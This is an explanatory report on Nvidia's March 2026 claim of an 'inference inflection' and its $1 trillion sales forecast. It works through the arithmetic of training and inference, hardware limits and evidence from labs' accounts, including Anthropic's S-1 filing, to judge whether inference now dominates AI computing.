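# Nvidia's $1 trillion forecast and the claim that AI computing is shifting from training to inference

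## What are training and inference, and what does Nvidia sell for them?

Nvidia is an American company that designs processors and, increasingly, whole computers for artificial intelligence. It first became known for its video game graphics chips. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, data centers accounted for $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion in revenue, according to its November results. On 16 March 2026 Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said he saw at least $1 trillion of demand through 2027 for its two current product generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. He attributed this demand to an "inference inflection", meaning that running AI models now drove the need for computers more than building them did, according to the transcript that Nvidia (2026) put online.

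Training is the computing that produces or improves a model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Inference is running a finished model to produce output. Both work on tokens, pieces of text that are often only part of a word. An English token averages about 0.75 words, though the newsletter jamwithai notes that the ratio varies widely for code, numbers and other languages. AI companies count and price the use of their models in tokens.

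### From raw text to an answer

Most companies keep their training recipes secret, but the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, publishes its own. *Olmo 3* (2025), its technical report on a family of open models, lets readers follow one model's training from start to finish. The larger model in the family has 32 billion parameters.

Pre-training comes first and uses the most text. The model predicts the next token at every position in a document. The training program compares the predictions with the real text, works out how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts them all slightly. Large groups of chips do this in parallel on different documents and combine their corrections. Olmo 3 processed about 5.5 trillion tokens this way. Its developers then did two shorter runs of roughly 100 billion tokens each on text chosen for quality and averaged the parameters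 from the two runs. They trained the resulting model on another 100 billion tokens, from a mix that included long documents, so that it could handle inputs of up to 65,000 tokens.

Everything after that is post-training, which had three stages for the reasoning version of Olmo 3, a model that writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The model first trained to imitate worked examples. It then trained on 200,000 pairs of answers, with a better and a worse answer to each prompt. Finally, it went through reinforcement learning on about 105,000 problems in mathematics, coding, instruction-following and chat. In this stage, the model generates several attempts at each problem and a checker scores them, for instance by comparing a result with the known answer or running code against tests. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make attempts that scored above the group's average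 more likely.

Once training stops, the parameters stay fixed. When a user sends a question, the chips run it through the model to generate one new token, add that token to the text, and run the model again. A 500-token answer takes 500 runs, according to an explainer from the software company Red Hat. A reasoning model may generate thousands of tokens before the user sees the first word of the answer.

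### How much arithmetic each takes

Nearly all the computation in both training and inference is multiplying large tables of parameters by the numbers that represent the text. Passing one token through the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so inference with a model of N parameters takes about 2N operations per token.

Training adds a pass in the opposite direction. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, derives the cost. For every table of parameters, the backward pass computes how the error would change if the parameters changed, which is what the correction needs, and how it would change if the table's inputs changed, which the program needs in order to continue to the layer before. Each of these calculations costs as much as the forward pass, so a token takes 2N operations forward and 4N backward.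 For D tokens of training text:

- training takes about 6 × N × D operations;
- inference takes about 2 × N operations per token, whether the model is reading or writing it.

EleutherAI, a research group, gives the same training formula and credits it to papers by OpenAI and DeepMind, which also tested it by experiment.

Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a few of their many blocks of parameters. For these models, N counts only the active parameters, the ones a given token uses. The formulas leave out attention, the step that relates each token to the ones before it. The arithmetic for attention grows with the length of the text, and in a large model it equals all the other arithmetic at around 64,000 tokens. The 2N figure is therefore too low for an agent (a model that runs in a loop with tools) working through a long file.

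A hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Each token at inference takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations, so inference matches the training run after 30 trillion tokens. That is three times the number of training tokens, a ratio that holds for a model of any size. If the average request uses 1,000 tokens, including the answer, a service handling a billion requests a day reaches 30 trillion tokens in a month. If agents raise the average to 10,000 tokens, it takes three days at the same number of requests. However, this comparison overstates inference relative to training because it compares all of a model's use with a single training run and excludes post-training, experiments and unreleased models.

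### Why writing is slower than reading

The time a chip takes depends on memory access as well as the number of operations. The chip has to fetch each parameter from memory before it can multiply by it, and the two stages of inference differ sharply in how many operations they perform per fetch.

During prefill, the model reads the whole input at once, so each parameter fetched once serves every token of the prompt. During decode, the model writes its output one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before, so the chip must go through all the active parameters again for every step. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) liken prefill to training because both are parallel and often limited by arithmetic, and they class decode as memory-bound.

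Nvidia's newest chip can read roughly 20 trillion bytes and perform roughly 20 quadrillion operations per second. If the invented model above stores each of its 100 billion parameters in one byte, reading them all takes about 5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.01 milliseconds. A lone user could therefore get at most about 200 tokens a second, and the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time. With a 1,000-token prompt in prefill, the reading still takes about 5 milliseconds but the arithmetic takes about 10, so arithmetic becomes the limit.

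Operators close much of this gap by serving many users together, so that one fetch of the parameters yields a token for each of them. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, writes the time per step for short texts as the larger of two quantities:

max( p × N / B , 2 × N × b / C )

Here p is the number of bytes per parameter, B the memory bandwidth, b the number of requests in the batch and C the operations per second. The two are equal when b = pC/2B, which for the chip above is 500 requests. A smaller batch leaves some of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused, while a larger one makes every user wait longer without reducing the chip time per request.

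Batching does not help with the KV cache, though. The cache stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each token the model has processed, and attention uses them to relate later tokens to that one. Prefill fills the cache, and decode reads it and adds to it. Without it, the model would have to process the entire text again at every step. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, needs about 500 kilobytes per token, according to *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026), so a 100,000-token conversation would occupy some 50 gigabytes. Users share the model's parameters, but each conversation has its own cache. As *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this is why memory bandwidth limits attention during decode however large the batch. Long conversations and agents therefore need the most memory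 capacity and bandwidth. Because prefill and decode have different hardware requirements, operators often run them on separate servers.

### Reinforcement learning, the border case

Reinforcement learning involves both training and inference. The model has to generate attempts before it can learn from their scores, and it generates them with the same token-by-token decoding used to serve customers.

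By the formulas, generating these answers should take less computation than training on them, at 2N operations per token against 6N. But generation usually takes more time, because decode uses the chips poorly. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour and Assuncao, 2026) measured generation at 49% of the average step's time, and 58% when the model reasoned at length. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model with answers of up to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% with limits of 32,000 or more. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generation took 70% of computing resources at 16,000 tokens. The share depends on the length of the answers, the size of the model and the way engineers arrange the work.

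Olmo 3 is a useful check because its developers reported how many servers they used for inference and training. The 32-billion-parameter model's attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the team used 20 servers to generate them and 8 for training. The training servers spent 75% of their time waiting for data. After adjusting for that, the team estimated the ratio of inference to training chip use at about five to one, though 20 inference servers to the equivalent of 2 busy training servers would be ten to one. The team's estimate for the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model was 14 to one. It also suspected that a better setup would change the ratio for the larger model.

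Other parts of post-training involve inference too. The Olmo team generated its 200,000 pairs of answers by running a strong and a weak model from the Qwen family, and it used the strong one again to grade chat answers during reinforcement learning.

Nvidia sells the chips for this work whether it is classified as training or inference. A laboratory can reasonably classify it as training because its purpose is to change parameters and no customer pays for the tokens. Someone who counts tokens generated, or chips busy with decode, will call most of it inference. Gholipour and Assuncao describe it as using the same software as a public service but "not ordinary serving", partly because each update changes the model and makes earlier attempts out of date, so the model has to generate new ones. Whether inference has overtaken training can depend on this classification alone, and also on whether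 one measures operations, chip-hours or money.

### The racks and who buys them

Nvidia now sells mostly complete systems rather than individual chips. The main product of the Blackwell generation is the Grace Blackwell NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack of electronics. It holds 72 Blackwell GPUs, which do the parallel arithmetic, and Grace CPUs, which handle general computing. NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection, lets the 72 GPUs work as one very large processor. Ma and Patterson point out that inference used to fit on one chip while training needed a supercomputer, but that inference with large language models also takes many chips, because the models' parameters need the memory of more than one.

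The later rack, Vera Rubin NVL72, has the same layout, with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, and had begun shipping by November 2026. CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin* compares single GPUs from the two generations, based on Nvidia's announcements of January 2026.

| Per GPU | Blackwell B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second, 4-bit numbers | 10 quadrillion | 35 quadrillion |
| Operations per second, 8-bit numbers | 5 quadrillion | 17.5 quadrillion |
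| Memory | 192 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth per second | 8 TB | up to 22 TB |

A later specification from CUDO Compute, a cloud provider, gives a lower bandwidth for Rubin of 19.2 terabytes per second. With either figure, arithmetic speed grew faster than memory bandwidth, which decode needs. Ma and Patterson calculate a similar gap for earlier Nvidia GPUs, whose arithmetic speed rose 80-fold, on one measure, from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

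Both racks do training and inference. Tom's Hardware lists Vera Rubin at 3.6 quintillion operations per second for inference and 2.5 quintillion for training. These are ratings of the same chips, and the inference rating applies when the chip can skip some of the multiplications, according to CUDO Compute's specification. In March, Huang promoted the rack's versatility, arguing that a rack good at "every single phase of AI" stays useful for longer. Nvidia has also begun to offer more specialized racks. One Vera Rubin rack contains only CPUs, 256 of them, and Nvidia markets it for reinforcement learning and agents, which need somewhere to run and test the code that models write. Another holds inference chips based on technology from the start-up Groq.

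Nvidia's largest buyers are the hyperscalers, the biggest cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Huang said in March that the top five made up 60% of Nvidia's business. He attributed the rest to regional clouds, "sovereign" clouds that serve national governments, industry and other firms. This second group includes neoclouds, whose main business is renting out AI computing. Two of them, CoreWeave and Nebius, were among the first to receive Vera Rubin racks. In the quarter to October 2026, hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of data center revenue and everyone else for $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. AI laboratories often don't buy from Nvidia directly. OpenAI, for example, rents computing from Microsoft and Oracle.

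Nvidia breaks down this revenue by type of customer, but not by how customers use the machines. Microsoft can use the same rack to train a model one month and answer questions the next, so evidence about the balance between training and inference has to come from the companies that run the racks.

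## What did Jensen Huang argue in March 2026?

Huang made his case in a speech of more than two hours at GTC, Nvidia's annual conference in San Jose. Most of the speech covered other topics, such as video game graphics, databases, robots and a computer for use in orbit. He began the argument for the trillion dollars about 45 minutes in and gave the figure about seven minutes later. He then said he would spend the rest of the time on whether the figure made sense.

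### From answering to working

Huang began by noting that investors had put $150 billion into AI start-ups, which he called the largest such investment in history. He attributed this to three products from the past two years.

Huang argued that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of 2022, made AI generative. "Computing used to be retrieval based," he said. "Now it's generative." A website can send the same stored page to a thousand readers, but a language model computes a new answer each time, so every question requires inference.

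OpenAI's o1, and then o3, brought reasoning to AI. According to Huang, reasoning let the models break problems into steps and ground their answers in research, and this reliability made ChatGPT use take off. He added that o1 was not much larger than earlier models. It used more computing because it processed more tokens, reading more context and writing far more before answering.

Huang called Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, the first agentic model, though it is a program built around Anthropic's models. Claude Code reads files, writes code, compiles and tests it, and tries again if something fails, and each round takes more inference. Huang said all of Nvidia's software engineers now had help from such agents. He argued that with agents like this, AI could finally do productive work, and "therefore the inflection point of inference has arrived", according to Nvidia's transcript.

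Two reasons support that "therefore": an agent uses many more tokens than a chatbot, and people pay for work. Huang explained the second more fully after he left the stage, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026). He told the interviewer, Ben Thompson, that nobody paid for search because information is useful but "not something you pay for". Companies pay engineers several hundred thousand dollars a year to write code, however, so they have a reason to pay for a tool that makes those engineers faster.

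Thompson asked whether coding might be a special case, since a program either runs or doesn't and an agent can check its own work. Huang replied that a carpenter can give an agent examples of a kitchen style, and the agent can compare its design with them and start again if the result falls short. He even thought AI did better where the standard was subjective, but he offered no evidence for this. The gap matters because if agents are worth paying for mainly in software development, the market is much smaller than the one he described to analysts that week. He told the analysts his guess was that the $2 trillion software industry would become an $8 trillion one that also resells tokens, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia GTC 2026* (2026), though he called the $8 trillion figure "a random number".

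Huang then said on stage that the computing needed for the work had risen 10,000-fold and usage perhaps 100-fold, which makes a million-fold rise in demand in two years. The transcript appears to be machine-generated (it renders Grace Blackwell as "Grace black wall"), so its numbers need a second source. Nvidia's live blog of the speech also gives a million-fold rise, but "over the last few years".

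Huang then described what he called a flywheel. If OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-ups "could just get more capacity, they could generate more tokens", their revenue would rise and their models would improve. He said that a year earlier Nvidia had seen $500 billion of demand for Blackwell and Rubin through 2026, and that he now saw at least $1 trillion through 2027. According to the live blog, the $1 trillion is counted from 2025, so it includes machines Nvidia had already sold. Constellation Research traces the $500 billion figure to GTC DC, a conference Nvidia held in Washington in October 2025, about five months before the March 2026 speech, not a year.

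### The argument as premises

Put in order, the argument runs as follows:

1. The main work of AI computers is now inference.
2. Each task takes far more computing than it did two years ago, and people set AI far more tasks.
3. AI companies would earn more if they had more computing, and the earnings would pay for still more.
4. Cheaper tokens enlarge demand.
5. Nvidia's machines are the best place to spend the money.

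Nvidia can therefore expect at least $1 trillion through 2027 for Blackwell and Rubin, and demand for computing will be "much higher than that".

Huang asserted premises 1 to 3 in quick succession, just before he gave the $1 trillion figure. He had made the point about cheaper computing much earlier, while describing CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for programming its chips. He made the case for Nvidia's machines throughout the speech and spent most of the half hour after the figure on it.

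Huang gave no measurement to show that inference is now the main workload. "It's way past training," he said, and he listed what AI now has to do: think, read, reason and act, all of which take inference. The list shows that inference has many uses, but not that it occupies more chips than training. Huang also used "inflection" in two senses, to mean that inference has begun to grow faster and that it has overtaken training. Nvidia made the stronger claim in a brochure, *2026 Highlights* (2026): "AI was defined by training. Now it is defined by inference." Yet in a video he narrated in the same keynote, Huang described pre-training, post-training and inference as all "in full steam", and as three separate ways of turning more computing into better AI.

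Nvidia's $1 trillion forecast does not depend on whether inference dominates AI computing. Nvidia's racks do both kinds of work, so the forecast could still come true if training took 70% of the world's AI chips and both workloads kept growing. The dominance of inference matters more for how long the spending lasts. Customers pay for tokens as they use them, whereas companies spend on training in the hope of later income, so a boom built on training would depend more on investors' willingness to wait for returns.

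The forecast does need computing per task and usage to grow, though by far less than a million-fold. Customers' need for computing has to grow faster than the amount of computing each dollar buys. This could happen even if training still used more computing than inference, because the premise concerns growth in computing rather than how it is split between the two.

The forecast also needs at least part of the flywheel, because someone has to pay for the machines. Through 2027 the money could come from investors or from the big cloud companies' cash, but the flywheel can sustain itself only if customers' revenue covers the bill. Huang told analysts he wished OpenAI and Anthropic were public companies, because everyone would then see start-ups "increase revenues by $1 billion or $2 billion a week". He presumably meant run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. If a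 company's weekly sales rose by $1 billion every week, its run-rate would reach $2.7 trillion after a year. Adding $1 billion to the run-rate each week means increasing weekly sales by about $20 million each week, which is still very fast growth.

The flywheel is also compatible with training dominating AI computing. A laboratory that reserves most of its chips for training has fewer left to serve customers, so it may turn away more business.

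Huang's main illustration of the link between computing and revenue was a slide about a data center with a gigawatt of power. He divided the power equally among four classes of service, from free to premium, multiplied the tokens by their prices, and concluded that Vera Rubin would bring in five times as much revenue as Blackwell. In *GTC 2026 recap*, Lockwood (2026), who writes about supercomputing, objects that the calculation leaves out what the hardware costs and how fast it loses value, and assumes that the chips are busy all year. Lockwood also doubts that anyone in the industry takes such revenue figures literally. A more basic problem is that the slide assumes a buyer for every token at the listed price, so it can't be evidence that those buyers exist.

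Huang said that falling computing costs encourage "new growth", but his argument requires usage to grow faster than costs fall. If a new rack cuts the cost of a token to a tenth, customers will spend more on racks only if they use more than ten times as many tokens. The larger the efficiency gains Nvidia advertises, the more usage has to grow to keep its sales rising. The same is true of training, where cheaper computing raises spending only if laboratories respond with bigger runs or more of them.

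Huang expected the market to split into grades of token, rather than offer one product that simply gets cheaper. Slow tokens would be free, and very fast ones from large models would cost perhaps $150 per million. Data Center Frontier's *Jensen Huang After the Keynote* (2026) reports that at a press briefing the next day he compared this to the iPhone, which began as a single model and became many. If he is right, average spending per token could hold steady even as each grade gets cheaper.

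The forecast depends on buyers choosing Nvidia. Huang argued that they should because its systems produce the most tokens from a fixed supply of power, and because they are versatile and last a long time. He said a chip with the wrong architecture is not cheap enough "even if it's free", because an empty gigawatt site costs about $40 billion over 15 years. Right after the speech, he gave Thompson different figures, saying that a complete site costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including $15 billion to $17 billion for land, power and buildings.

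The difference affects how many tokens a cheaper rival would need to produce to compete with Nvidia. On the figures he gave Thompson, and leaving electricity aside, free computers would cut the cost of the site by about 70%. A rival giving its computers away would then have a lower cost per token if they produced a third as many tokens as Nvidia's. If the empty site cost $40 billion, they would have to produce about half as many. No rival gives its computers away, but the cost of the empty site also limits how much a rival can gain by charging less.

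The claims that inference dominates and that Nvidia's machines are the best buy are also in tension. Versatility is worth most to a customer who doesn't know how much training and how much inference it will do, so a customer who is certain that nearly all of its work will be inference has more reason to consider chips that do only that. Nvidia's Groq-based chip is one of these. Huang described it as "designed just for inference" and suggested it for about a quarter of a data center with a lot of high-value coding work. He told Thompson that the added expense isn't worth it for a service where two thirds of the users pay nothing.

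### More demand than supply, or more sales than forecast

Huang's conclusion contains two predictions that are easy to confuse. One is that customers will want more computing than they can get. On stage he said "we are going to be short", and that he was certain demand for computing would exceed $1 trillion. This is the prediction that Angelo (2026) reported for Fortune in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang thinks $1 trillion won't be enough to meet AI demand*. As evidence, Huang said that short-term rental prices for GPUs were climbing, that nobody could find a spare one, and that cloud companies were charging more even for Ampere, a generation of chips Nvidia had started shipping six years earlier.

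The next day Huang added that Nvidia's sales would beat the forecast. Investors had reacted coolly to the $1 trillion figure, which doubled the earlier one but also covered an additional year. In CNBC's *Transcript* (2026) of a television interview, Huang replied that Nvidia still had 21 months to take new orders, and that the figure left out other products, such as stand-alone CPUs and Groq systems. Quartr's *NVIDIA (NVDA) GTC Financial Analyst Q&A summary* (2026) puts the potential addition from such products at 25% to 50%. They would add to Nvidia's revenue, but the forecast counts only Blackwell and Rubin, so only more orders for those two could make it too low.

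A shortage does not guarantee higher sales. If customers lack electricity or buildings, or if Nvidia's suppliers can't make enough memory, the unmet demand leads to waiting lists and higher rents, but Nvidia ships no more racks than before. Nvidia could also pass a trillion dollars in sales without a shortage, with all customers getting what they order.

When Thompson asked what was holding the industry back, Huang said it was nearly everything: "You couldn't double anything, really." He also said that Nvidia's supply chain could support all the demand he saw coming, which seems to conflict with his warning on stage of a shortage. Both statements can be true if the bottleneck lies outside Nvidia, and he most wanted land, power and buildings to become available faster. In that case, Nvidia's sales depend on how quickly other companies build. Falling rents and idle chips would be evidence against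 the shortage, but the sales prediction can only be checked against Nvidia's accounts up to the end of 2027.

### How the inference thesis developed

Huang was comparing data centers to factories well before he focused on inference. Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang about Manufacturing Intelligence*, from 2022, describes a GTC keynote about "AI creating AI via machine learning", which emphasized making models. Huang also cited a million-fold figure then, but for how much Nvidia's approach had sped up computing.

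By GTC in March 2025, Huang was describing the factory's output as tokens. He showed a chart of how many tokens a data center can produce against how fast each user receives them, and he introduced Dynamo, software that divides inference work among many chips. He showed the chart again in 2026, and Lockwood noticed that the revenue slides were also the 2025 slides with newer chips filled in. But as Thompson recalled it, Huang had said in 2025 that Nvidia's GPUs could cover the whole range from cheap bulk tokens to very fast ones. In 2026 he wanted Groq's chips for the fast end.

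In September 2025, Nvidia announced another inference chip, Rubin CPX, for models that read very long inputs. It licensed Groq's technology that December, and Lockwood points out that Huang did not mention Rubin CPX in March 2026. Huang told Thompson that work with Groq had begun perhaps six months before the deal, which would be before Nvidia announced Rubin CPX. Nvidia seems to have been sure there was a market for inference before it was sure which hardware to use.

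Huang's reasons for the sales forecast narrowed over the same period. On Nvidia's earnings call in November 2025, its finance chief, Colette Kress, put expected Blackwell and Rubin revenue at $500 billion. Huang asked investors on that call to consider "three fundamental dynamics", according to a translated report on Longport, a brokerage platform. The last of these was agents, together with AI for robots and other machines. In March he put the inference inflection first, though he still mentioned that search engines and recommendation systems were moving onto GPUs.

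Huang also called 2025 "NVIDIA's year of inference" in the March 2026 keynote. He meant that Nvidia rebuilt its products around inference that year, with the 72-GPU rack, a 4-bit number format and Dynamo, and he said this work "drove this inflection point". When a reporter at the press briefing asked whether Nvidia had been slow to notice the shift from training, Huang denied it and cited the same three products. His GTC 2025 presentation supports him on the timing.

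Huang's term was "inference inflection", which Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO heralds 'inference inflection' as next phase of AI boom* (2026) kept. The phrase "era of inference", which often appears in accounts of the speech, came from others. The headline of a translated Chinese report, ChainCatcher's *Huang Renxun's full GTC speech* (2026), includes "The era of inference has arrived", and Data Center Frontier titled part of its account of the briefing "From Training Era to Inference Era". Nvidia's website has since advertised a Huang keynote on "the new era of inference". The word "era" suggests that inference has replaced training at the center of the business, which "inflection" doesn't necessarily imply.

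Lockwood thinks Nvidia has shifted its message to inference because it is winning there, whereas it does not lead in training and has no obvious way to pull ahead. None of the three top-ranked models at the time of the conference, two from Anthropic and one from Google, relied exclusively on Nvidia's technology. Huang's claim about inference may still be true, but his commercial interest in it is a good reason to look for figures from companies that don't sell the chips.

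## How much AI computing was inference rather than training?

Published figures for inference range from less than a third of one company's computing bill to nine tenths of AI's energy use. They differ partly because they measure different things. A laboratory's accounts may separate the cost of research and development from the cost of serving customers, while other figures measure electricity, data center capacity or Nvidia's revenue. When Huang said that AI was "way past training", he didn't specify a measure, so his claim could be true by some measures and false by others.

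### The evidence in March 2026

In early 2024, Nvidia estimated that inference accounted for about 40% of its data center revenue. This can only have been a rough figure, because Nvidia's biggest customers are cloud companies, which decide what to run on the machines after buying them or let their own customers decide.

On Nvidia's earnings call of 19 November 2025, a Goldman Sachs analyst cited the 40% figure and asked what inference's share might be in a year. Huang said it was "hard to know exactly what the percentage will be" and gave no number, according to the transcript of NVIDIA's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). He said Nvidia hoped inference would be a very large part of the market, because that would mean people were using AI more often and in more applications. Four months before the GTC speech, then, Huang was describing the dominance of inference as a hope. The balance may have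 shifted in those four months, but he gave no figures for them either.

In the press release that NVIDIA (2025) issued with its results that day, Huang also said demand was compounding "across training and inference — each growing exponentially". On the call he said the same of post-training, and he passed on a message from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that pre-training and post-training were both still producing gains. These statements fit the video in the March keynote, with its three "scaling laws in full steam", better than they fit "way past training". Later in the keynote, Huang went further and called inference "the workload of AI factories", according to Nvidia's transcript.

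These statements don't strictly contradict each other, since two quantities can both grow exponentially while one grows faster. If inference starts at 40% of the total, it is two thirds the size of training. To reach half, its growth factor has to be 1.5 times that of training, which seems modest for two years in which reasoning models and coding agents came into use. To reach 80%, which is closer to what "way past" suggests, its growth factor has to be six times that of training, and nothing Huang said in November or March supports so large a difference.

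The most detailed outside estimate at the time put inference at less than 30% of OpenAI's spending on computing in 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, published the estimate in October 2025, working largely from press reports about the company's finances. It estimated that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development, including all training, and about $2 billion on running models for users. Coding agents were still rare in 2024, so the estimate can't refute a claim about March 2026. But if inference was far ahead by then, OpenAI must either have reversed its priorities in little more than a year or been an exception.

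### When serving catches up with one training run

Huang's claim sounds plausible partly because a company trains a model once and then runs it for months. As the first section showed, serving a model has used as much computing as training it once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is 45 trillion. A popular model can reach that total quickly. Users in China used more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, according to official figures in *推理时代，中国算力的机会在哪里* (冀, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. At that rate, it takes less than eight hours to reach 45 trillion, though many models share the traffic.

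The calculation assumes that users get their answers from the large model itself, but companies often send simple questions to smaller models. If the model that answers has a tenth of the parameters, break-even with the large model's training run rises from 45 trillion tokens to 450 trillion.

It also assumes that the chips process every token from scratch. When many requests begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions or a file that an agent keeps rereading, the provider can store the intermediate results and reuse them. The usage figures still include those tokens, but processing them takes little computing. A company's token count can therefore grow much faster than the amount of computing it uses.

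Counting chip time instead of operations moves the result in the opposite direction, because decode often leaves a chip's arithmetic units waiting for memory. If chips reached 40% of their rated speed in training but only 10% in serving, each operation would take four times as much chip time in serving, and break-even would fall to about 11 trillion tokens. These percentages are invented, but they show that the choice of unit alone can change the break-even point by a factor of four. Chip time is the more useful unit for Nvidia's forecast, because customers buy whole chips or rent them by the hour, whether or not the arithmetic units are busy.

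### How long a large training run takes

A second calculation starts from the size of the training run. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer said in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the further remark that "in many cases they used considerably less" and reports a clarification from Anthropic's side that the total includes reinforcement learning. Another user replied that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more.

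Take a run of exactly 10²⁶ operations on 400,000 Blackwell chips. Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with the 16-bit numbers common in training. Chips in a large run also have to wait for data and for each other, so assume they achieve 40% of that speed:

10²⁶ / (400,000 × 0.4 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵) = 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days

A cluster of 400,000 chips is large but no longer extraordinary. Kress said on the November 2025 call that a single agreement with Saudi Arabia covered 400,000 to 600,000 GPUs over three years. If a company with such a cluster trained ten models of this size in a year, the runs would keep it busy for 29 days in total. This does not show that inference would fill the other eleven months.

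### What the final run leaves out

Neither calculation settles the question, because both compare inference with only the final training run, which produces the released model. Before that run, researchers train many smaller models to test mixtures of text, design changes and training settings. Some large runs fail, and others produce models that the company never releases. Reinforcement learning can also take more computing than pre-training, though Kaplan's figure already includes it. After a release, the company uses its research chips to develop the next model.

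The break-even formula can account for this. If the final run is a fraction f of all the computing used in a model's research and development, serving matches that total only after 3 × D / f tokens. With 15 trillion training tokens and f equal to one fifth, that means 225 trillion tokens instead of 45 trillion. Laboratories rarely publish f, but Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's $5 billion went to experiments and other research and only a minority to the final runs of released models, which suggests that f can be small.

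Anthropic's accounts suggest the same. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before first selling shares to the public, was filed on 26 October 2026 and breaks down $8.9 billion in computing costs for the first half of 2026. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), published by Tom's Hardware, reports that most of the money went to research and development and an estimated less than a third to serving customers. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) gives a matching total, with computing and infrastructure at 55% of $16.3 billion in revenue.

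The three-day run takes about 28 million chip-hours, which would cost about $110 million at an assumed price of $4 per chip-hour. Half of Anthropic's bill would pay for 40 such runs in six months, far more than the number of models it released. Anthropic also uses other companies' chips at other prices, and its largest models may have needed several times 10²⁶ operations. Even so, most of the research money must have gone to something other than the final training runs.

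### What Anthropic's figures mean for Huang's claim

The filing is better evidence than anything available in March. It covers a period that includes Huang's speech, and companies have legal reasons to be careful with figures they give investors. It also concerns the maker of Claude Code, Huang's main example of a product that brought on the inference inflection. If serving customers accounted for less than a third of that company's computing costs, it had not overtaken research and development at one of the companies where Huang's case should have been strongest.

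However, some research and development computing is inference that no customer sees, mainly the attempts that models generate during reinforcement learning.

A small amount of this work could change the result. Suppose a laboratory uses 30% of its chip time to serve customers and 70% for research. Total inference would pass half of all chip time once inference made up 29% of research computing. If half of research computing went to reinforcement learning, and generating attempts took 70% of that (well within the range of the measurements in the first section), generation alone would make up 35% of research computing. Inference would then take about 54% of all chip time, even though the company's accounts would still show that it spends mainly on developing models.

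Agents that do research add to this kind of inference. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* described how the company allocates computing. Anthropic estimated that research carried out by AI used about 12% of its research and development computing during one week in July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The 12% presumably includes both the tokens that agents generate and the experiments they start, so it can't all be counted as inference. It is also a share of research computing only, so it doesn't show how much computing went to customers.

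Huang can therefore be right if he meant that the chips now spend most of their time generating tokens, but he was wrong about Anthropic if he meant that they spend most of it serving paying users. His flywheel argument depends on the second meaning, because tokens generated during training bring in no revenue and are, like pre-training, an investment in a later product.

The split at Anthropic may also have changed since June. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year. The increase could have gone mostly to customers or mostly to research. Zinner reports that Anthropic commits to capacity in advance and may have to pay for it even if it goes unused, so the company may be able to switch much of that capacity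 between the two. When customers need less than expected, research can use the remainder at little extra cost, and when demand jumps, research may have to wait. The split in any half-year therefore depends partly on how well the company predicted its sales.

### From a few laboratories to the whole world

Laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic use only a minority of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) counts chips in H100-equivalents, based on an Nvidia chip from the generation before Blackwell. Its best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI together had fewer than 4 million at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. The world total is based on estimated chip sales and assumes that chips start operating about three months after they are sold. A summary in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the three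 companies' share of the world's AI computing in 2025 at 20–30%.

So the global share depends mostly on everyone else. Suppose the three laboratories use 25% of the world's AI computing and devote 30% of that to serving customers. Their inference would then be 7.5% of the world's AI computing. For inference to reach half of the world's total, it would have to make up about 57% of everyone else's computing. This is quite plausible, since many companies run AI models without training a large one.

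Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses slightly under half of the company's AI computing. The rest presumably goes to Google's products and cloud customers. This is the closest available figure to a split between training and inference at Google, but it doesn't measure inference, because DeepMind's share may include running models and cloud customers may be training their own.

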